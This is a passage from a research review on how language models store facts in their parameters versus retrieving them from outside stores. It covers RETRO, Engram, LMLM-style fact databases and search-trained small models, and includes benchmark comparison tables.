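In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to recall facts better by giving it a large set of trivia questions and rewarding right answers, without showing it how to reason. On new questions from the same collection, its recall rose from 60.1 to 70 percent. It also improved by about 4 points on a set of questions that people had typed into Google, and by 2 points on questions that need two facts. On SimpleQA, it rose only from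 3.5 to 4.1 percent. Training can improve a model's access to facts it has stored, but it does little for facts it never stored. Li similarly found that reasoning added about 2 points on average to a model's recall and nothing at the most obscure level.

The accuracy of fast answers therefore underestimates what a model knows, and some of what Yang and colleagues credited to reasoning may be recall. Their finding that reasoning does not help with history may still be correct for their test. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, so the model only has to recognise it, and searching memory helps less. In Gekhman's tests the model had to produce the answer itself.

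### Facts, procedures and what the principle covers

If reasoning is not simply retrieval, a model must learn it from something in its training text. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated what that is in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from their training text. For each model they chose 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. They then estimated how much each document had contributed to each answer. Measuring this directly would mean removing the document, training the model again and checking whether the answer became less likely. That would take far too much computation, so they used an approximation called an influence function.

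The factual answers depended on different documents for each question. The answer itself appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the factual questions in the smaller model and 30 percent in the larger, but almost never for the mathematical questions. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others, even when the numbers differed. Many of the most influential documents for these questions gave the formula for a slope or code that calculates one, and code was far more common among them than in the training text overall.

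Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures and applied them to new cases. The evidence is good for simple mathematics, but it comes from three easy kinds of problem and a small part of the training text. It also shows procedures carrying over only between problems of the same kind, and it is still unknown whether some documents teach methods that work across many kinds.

Lenat and Feigenbaum's knowledge principle distinguishes knowledge specific to a field from general methods. Field-specific knowledge includes both facts, such as the date of a battle, and procedures, such as the formula for a slope. General methods include checking an answer before giving it, listing what you know about the subject, and trying another approach when the first one fails.

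Li describes reasoning as the part of a model's ability that compresses well, but that part includes slope formulas as well as general methods, so it is partly the kind of knowledge Lenat and Feigenbaum meant. Ruis's result supports their view, because it shows specific knowledge where one might have expected a general power of reasoning. The finding that reasoning improves recall of Nepalese kings is better evidence for general methods, since listing related facts works in any subject, but it works only because the model has stored those facts.

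The experiments weaken the case for a large knowledge base. One procedure can help answer any number of questions, while a fact usually helps with only a few. If expert work depends mostly on procedures, a system may need a good deal of specific knowledge and still be small. The small rule bases of the early expert systems are further evidence for this.

### The cognitive core

In June 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on AI, proposed a design based on this possibility. His "cognitive core" is a model with a few billion parameters that gives up as much encyclopaedic knowledge as possible in exchange for ability and runs all the time on an ordinary computer. It would not store the date when William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would recognise the name and look the date up. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that October, he suggested that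 a billion parameters might eventually be enough. He thought that today's models are so large mainly because they memorise the internet, most of which is rubbish, and that this memory may even hinder them. He suggested that large models could help build smaller ones by picking out the small part of the text that teaches thinking.

Ma and Hewitt's results for models of different sizes show how much a model's reasoning ability and stored knowledge can differ. MATH is a set of competition problems, and TriviaQA is the trivia collection they used for training. These are the scores with reasoning on, before any of that training.

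| Model | Parameters | MATH | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 64.9% | 12.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 7 billion | 85.8% | 55.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 80.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Undisclosed | 90.4% | 90.8% |

The smallest model solved almost three-quarters as many mathematics problems as GPT-5.2 but answered about a seventh as many trivia questions. Olmo came within five points of GPT-5.2 in mathematics. The tiny puzzle-solving networks show the same pattern in a more extreme form, on a much narrower range of tasks. Merullo and colleagues also suggest their results could mean that developers can train smaller models to specialise in reasoning. They have not tried this, and their edit did not make the model smaller.

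There is good reason to doubt that this would work outside mathematics. Competition problems contain almost everything the solver needs apart from a modest stock of methods, but problems in law and medicine do not. Lawyers use many procedures, and many of these apply to only one kind of case, so a core that could do legal work might have to be much larger. In Yang's study, reasoning at length slightly hurt performance in law on average. It also led the smallest models to change a large share of their right answers to wrong ones, and Yang and colleagues think this is partly because models that know less bring more false information into their reasoning. The work on recall adds to the doubt. If models find answers through related facts, and false ones mislead them, then removing most of the facts could damage their reasoning too.

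Looking things up does not remove the need for knowledge either. Karpathy's own example requires the core to recognise William the Conqueror, and a core that had never encountered a disease would not look it up. Hirsch made the same point about pupils and encyclopedias.

The small models also depend heavily on large ones. DeepSeek trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the table on reasoning written by the far larger R1, and Karpathy's plan also needs large models to select the training text. This does not rule out the core, since a textbook can be much shorter than the reading its author did, but somebody still has to build the large store of knowledge first.

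Developers have so far not reduced the knowledge in their strongest models. On Li's questions, GPT-5.5 answered 82.6 percent correctly, compared with 68 to 72 percent for the four releases before it. One commenter on the post by Sturb and LawrenceC expected companies to stop using parameters to store very rare facts, because other training would be worth more, and was surprised that they had not already done so. The companies may want a product that can answer trivia questions. The parameters that hold the trivia may also be useful for other things, but nobody can yet separate the two uses well enough to tell.

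## Knowledge kept outside the model

Li found that the number of obscure facts a model can recall depends mainly on how many parameters it has, so a small model that must answer questions about everything needs to get most of its facts from an outside source. The 1987 definition of the knowledge principle allows for this. But a system may need a good deal of knowledge before it can use an outside source at all, as Hirsch argued about pupils and encyclopedias.

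### Retrieval step by step

Suppose someone asks when the bandleader of King Crimson was born. A typical retrieval system works like this:

1. The program turns the question into a query. Simple systems use the question as it stands. In others the language model writes the query, for example "Robert Fripp birth year".
2. A search program ranks the passages in the store against the query. One common method, BM25, looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. Another turns the query and every passage into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and picks the closest passages.
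3. The program adds the best few passages to the model's input, along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer, drawing on the passages and on its own parameters. Some systems let it search again first.

The query in the first step is an example from *Open Deep Search* (2025), which describes a search system built on open models. My question about King Crimson does not contain Fripp's name, so a model has to remember it or find it with an earlier search.

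### RETRO and the size of the store

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's RETRO, an early system on a very large scale. A token is a word or a piece of one. RETRO divides its text into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, it finds similar chunks in the store and fetches them along with the text that followed them, which often gives a good hint of what comes next. RETRO searches with the text itself, so nobody has to write a query.

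A RETRO model with 7.5 billion parameters, retrieving text from a store of 1.75 trillion tokens, predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with 25 times fewer parameters. It also correctly answered 45.5 percent of test questions that people had typed into Google, compared with 30.4 percent for a model of similar size without retrieval.

Borgeaud and colleagues also varied the size of the store, as MYCIN's builders could have done with its rules. The table shows their results on a set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. At a perplexity of 4, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

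| Store | Tokens in the store | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 23.0 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 19.0 |
| 1% of RETRO's mixed collection | 18 billion | 20.3 |
| 10% of the collection | 179 billion | 15.0 |
| All of the collection | 1.8 trillion | 3.9 |

More text helped greatly, but the last figure is inflated because some of the test articles overlapped with text in the store, so RETRO could partly copy the answers. Wikipedia alone also did better than a mixed store four times its size, which fits Feigenbaum's emphasis on specific knowledge. RETRO did no better than the ordinary model on mathematics problems, and Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that the passages it found for them were not useful.

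### Small models that search the web

SimpleQA, the factual test from the previous section, has 4,326 questions, each with a single indisputable answer. Its makers chose questions that were difficult for GPT-4, so models do badly on it when they answer from memory. *Jan-nano Technical Report* (Dao and Vu, 2025) describes a model with 4 billion parameters, trained to find answers with search tools instead of remembering them. The other scores below come from *Open Deep Search*.

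| System | Searches | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 28.9% |
| GPT-4o | No | 38.2% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | No | 42.7% |
| Jan-nano, 4 billion parameters | Yes | 83.2% |
| Open Deep Search, version 2 | Yes | 88.3% |

GPT-OSS-20B, five times the size of Jan-nano, scored about 4 percent from memory in Ma and Hewitt's tests. Search helps far more than size on these questions, but they are fairly easy for search because they ask for published facts. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of the test, reports nearly perfect scores when large models can also use tools, and recommends the test only for measuring what models remember.

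The same search engine does not help every model equally. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) describes a small experiment with French trivia questions. Llama-3.1-8B got 51 percent right from memory and 63 percent with a search tool, while Qwen3.5-9B got 47 percent from memory and 79 percent with search. According to the paper, the newer Qwen model, which had more training with tools, probably wrote better queries. If so, Qwen's 16-point lead with search came from skill at searching, since Llama answered more questions correctly from memory.

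### Training a model to leave facts out

In these systems the model learns whatever facts it can during training and learns to search afterwards. Some researchers have tried to keep facts out of the parameters from the start.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, used a small language model to mark specific facts in Wikipedia, such as Napoleon's date of birth. This produced a database of 54.6 million entries, each linking a thing and a relation to a value. They then trained new models on the marked text without rewarding them for predicting the values. The models learned that people have a birthplace and a birth date, and learned to look these up when needed. Cyc's engineers, by contrast, wrote down mainly what everybody knows.

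A model with 382 million parameters that kept knowledge outside itself wrote biographies in which about 32 percent of the statements were correct. The figure was 14 percent for an ordinary model of the same size and 34 percent for LLaMA 2, which has 7 billion parameters. The model with outside knowledge did as well as the ordinary one on tests of general language understanding.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by letting the model search without writing a query. When the model needs a fact, it produces a special marker, and the program searches the store using the network's internal state at that point. The program inserts the closest fact into the text, and the model continues. The table compares this model, which has 360 million parameters and a store of about 240 million facts, with others that have no store. PopQA concentrates on obscure subjects.

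| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 360 million parameters | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 |
| Ordinary model, 1.7 billion parameters | 45.1 | 24.0 | 2.1 |
| Co-LMLM, 360 million parameters | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 |
| The same, with the store switched off | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 |

The larger ordinary model, which was also trained on far more text, still did better on general trivia, but the store was much more useful for obscure facts. The score of 21.7 is about the same as GPT-4o mini's. Without the store, the model did worse than an ordinary model trained on the same text (bottom row), which confirms that the facts were mostly in the store.

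This arrangement also lets anyone read and correct the entries, as Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted from explicit knowledge. Deleting an entry makes the model forget that fact without damaging its other abilities. A program wrote these entries, whereas people wrote Cyc's by hand, which was most of the work of building it.

### A lookup table inside the network

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made R1, has tried something between parametric knowledge and a library. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) added a large table called Engram to a language model. As the model processes text, a fixed formula converts the last two or three tokens, such as "Princess of Wales", into row numbers. The program fetches those rows, which hold numbers learned during training, and the network uses more or less of them depending on the context. People can't read the rows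 as facts, so Engram is closer to parametric knowledge.

Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each. The baseline had 72 blocks of parameters, called experts, in each layer and used only a few of them for each token. The Engram model had 17 fewer experts in each layer and used the freed parameters for a table of 5.7 billion parameters. Both models were trained on the same text and did the same amount of computation per token.

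| Test | What it asks for | Baseline | With Engram |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Obscure facts | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA | General trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning problems | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| HumanEval | Short computer programs | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The memory helped most on reasoning problems and hardly at all on obscure facts, though you might expect it to help most with memory questions. Li's results make the small gain on obscure facts less surprising, because the two models had the same total number of parameters and so about the same capacity to store facts.

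Cheng and colleagues suggest that Engram improves reasoning by freeing early layers that an ordinary network wastes on working out what familiar phrases mean. In one earlier study, a network needed six layers to connect "Wales" to Diana, Princess of Wales. With Engram, the network's fifth layer resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the baseline. This explanation is plausible, but resemblance between layers is indirect evidence for it.

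They also tried different ways of dividing a fixed budget of spare parameters between the table and the experts. The model performed best when the table got 20 to 25 percent. A larger share made the model worse, because a table cannot compute anything.

Increasing the table to 18.5 billion parameters, with everything else unchanged, raised the PopQA score to 21.2 and the TriviaQA score to 51.8. These are modest gains for 13 billion extra parameters, but the table can be stored in a computer's ordinary memory instead of the scarce, expensive memory on its graphics chips. In one test, a table of 100 billion parameters slowed the model by less than 3 percent.

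### What a model has to know first

Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed out that a system can search for a solution, or even for a way of searching, but it must eventually rely on what it already knows. Their well-formedness threshold is the minimum knowledge needed to state a task. A system that uses retrieval must meet this threshold to write the query, and again to judge the results.

*SSRL* (2025) describes models that practised searching in simulation, without a real search engine. The researchers replaced either the first or the last set of search results in a model's answer with real ones and let it answer again. They found that the first search and its results shape everything that follows, so a model has trouble recovering from a bad start.

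In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) tested query writing. They trained models called QueryLM on ordinary text with search queries and results inserted by another program, so the models learned to search from the beginning. They also trained ordinary models with the same amount of computing and taught them to search afterwards. When a stronger model with 30 billion parameters wrote the queries for both groups, the ordinary models improved more than QueryLM did, which suggests that poor queries had been holding the ordinary models back.

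Knowing when to search is also a skill. Feldman and colleagues raised their model's scores by up to 9.3 points by forcing it to look something up before it answered. Most of its mistakes on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong fact, and it rarely misused the right one.

Longer passages are harder to use. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) sorted questions by whether each of four small models could answer them from memory, then gave the models passages guaranteed to contain the words of the answer. The table gives the share answered correctly with the passage supplied. The smallest model, with 360 million parameters, scored zero both on questions it had answered from memory and on those it had not, though it had known only 11 answers.

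| Model size | Questions it could not answer from memory | Questions it could answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10.0% | 43.0% |
| 3 billion | 12.8% | 54.4% |
| 7 billion | 14.6% | 58.4% |

Pandey concludes from the second column that using the text is the main bottleneck for small models, but I doubt that the test is fair to them. He searched for each answer's words in a sample of about 2 percent of English Wikipedia and found them for 76 percent of the questions. That is far too many for the passages to all be about the questions, since an answer like "France" appears in plenty of irrelevant passages. Dropping the 15 percent of passages that scored lowest made little difference, but that may not have been enough. He also marked strictly, and more lenient marking raises the 14.6 to about 21.

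The third column is more convincing. Extra text made the 7-billion-parameter model get wrong about four in ten of the questions it had answered correctly without it. Telling a 3-billion-parameter model to use the text only if it helped did not solve the problem.

The quality of the store also matters. Pandey found that retrieval lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by about seven points, although web search raised its score on French trivia by 12. His store was so small that the best search method's top five passages contained the answer for only 16 percent of questions. A model that is poor at judging passages does much better when most of the ones it is given are relevant.

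A system also has to reject false passages, and a small memory makes this harder. Ponkshe and colleagues edited some of the evidence to support a wrong answer, for example that Einstein was born in 1889 instead of 1879. With the search queries held fixed, QueryLM followed the evidence more closely than the ordinary models, whether the evidence was true or false, and did worse than they did without evidence. Ponkshe and colleagues regard following the evidence closely as an advantage, because people can update the model's answers by updating the source. They are right as long as the source is reliable, but a model that has not stored Einstein's date of birth cannot detect the error.

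### How small the inner store can be

Two experiments come close to removing a model's knowledge while leaving the text in front of it unchanged. The edit by Merullo and colleagues damaged recall much more than the ability to answer from a supplied text. Switching off Engram had a similar but more drastic effect. Factual scores fell to between 29 and 44 percent of their original level, while reading comprehension kept 81 to 93 percent. Cheng and colleagues warn that the network had never trained without its table, which could distort the results. But a model can evidently lose a large share of its facts and still read well, at least when someone has already chosen a relevant and truthful passage for it.

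There does seem to be a limit to how much knowledge can be kept outside the model. A QueryLM model with 360 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia, answered 12 percent of single-fact questions with search, compared with 3 percent for an ordinary model without search. On questions that need several facts, it reached 6 percent. Training on perfect search results did not help, because it made a model rely more on whatever it retrieved, and the model then did worse with real, messier results.

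Making a model larger also helps above the minimum size. RETRO's smallest model could use up to 10 retrieved passages for each chunk, and its largest up to 40. With the stronger model writing the queries, QueryLM beat the ordinary models at 400 million and 1.4 billion parameters but lost at 3.3 billion. Ponkshe and colleagues think larger models may have caught up because they know more and reason better about what they read.

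Jan-nano's 4 billion parameters are enough for short factual questions, which is in line with the few billion Karpathy had in mind for his cognitive core. The knowledge store outside the model has to be much bigger, and the size needed depends on the questions. Feldman and colleagues enlarged theirs from 240 million facts to 2.2 billion. This didn't improve their model's predictions of text about subjects that Wikipedia covers, but it made the model much better at predicting general web pages.

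All of these systems keep grammar and common sense in their parameters and store only particular facts outside the model. Expert work also depends on procedures, and there is much less evidence that those can be stored outside the model. RETRO could retrieve from well over a trillion tokens of books, web pages and code, but this did not make it better at mathematics.
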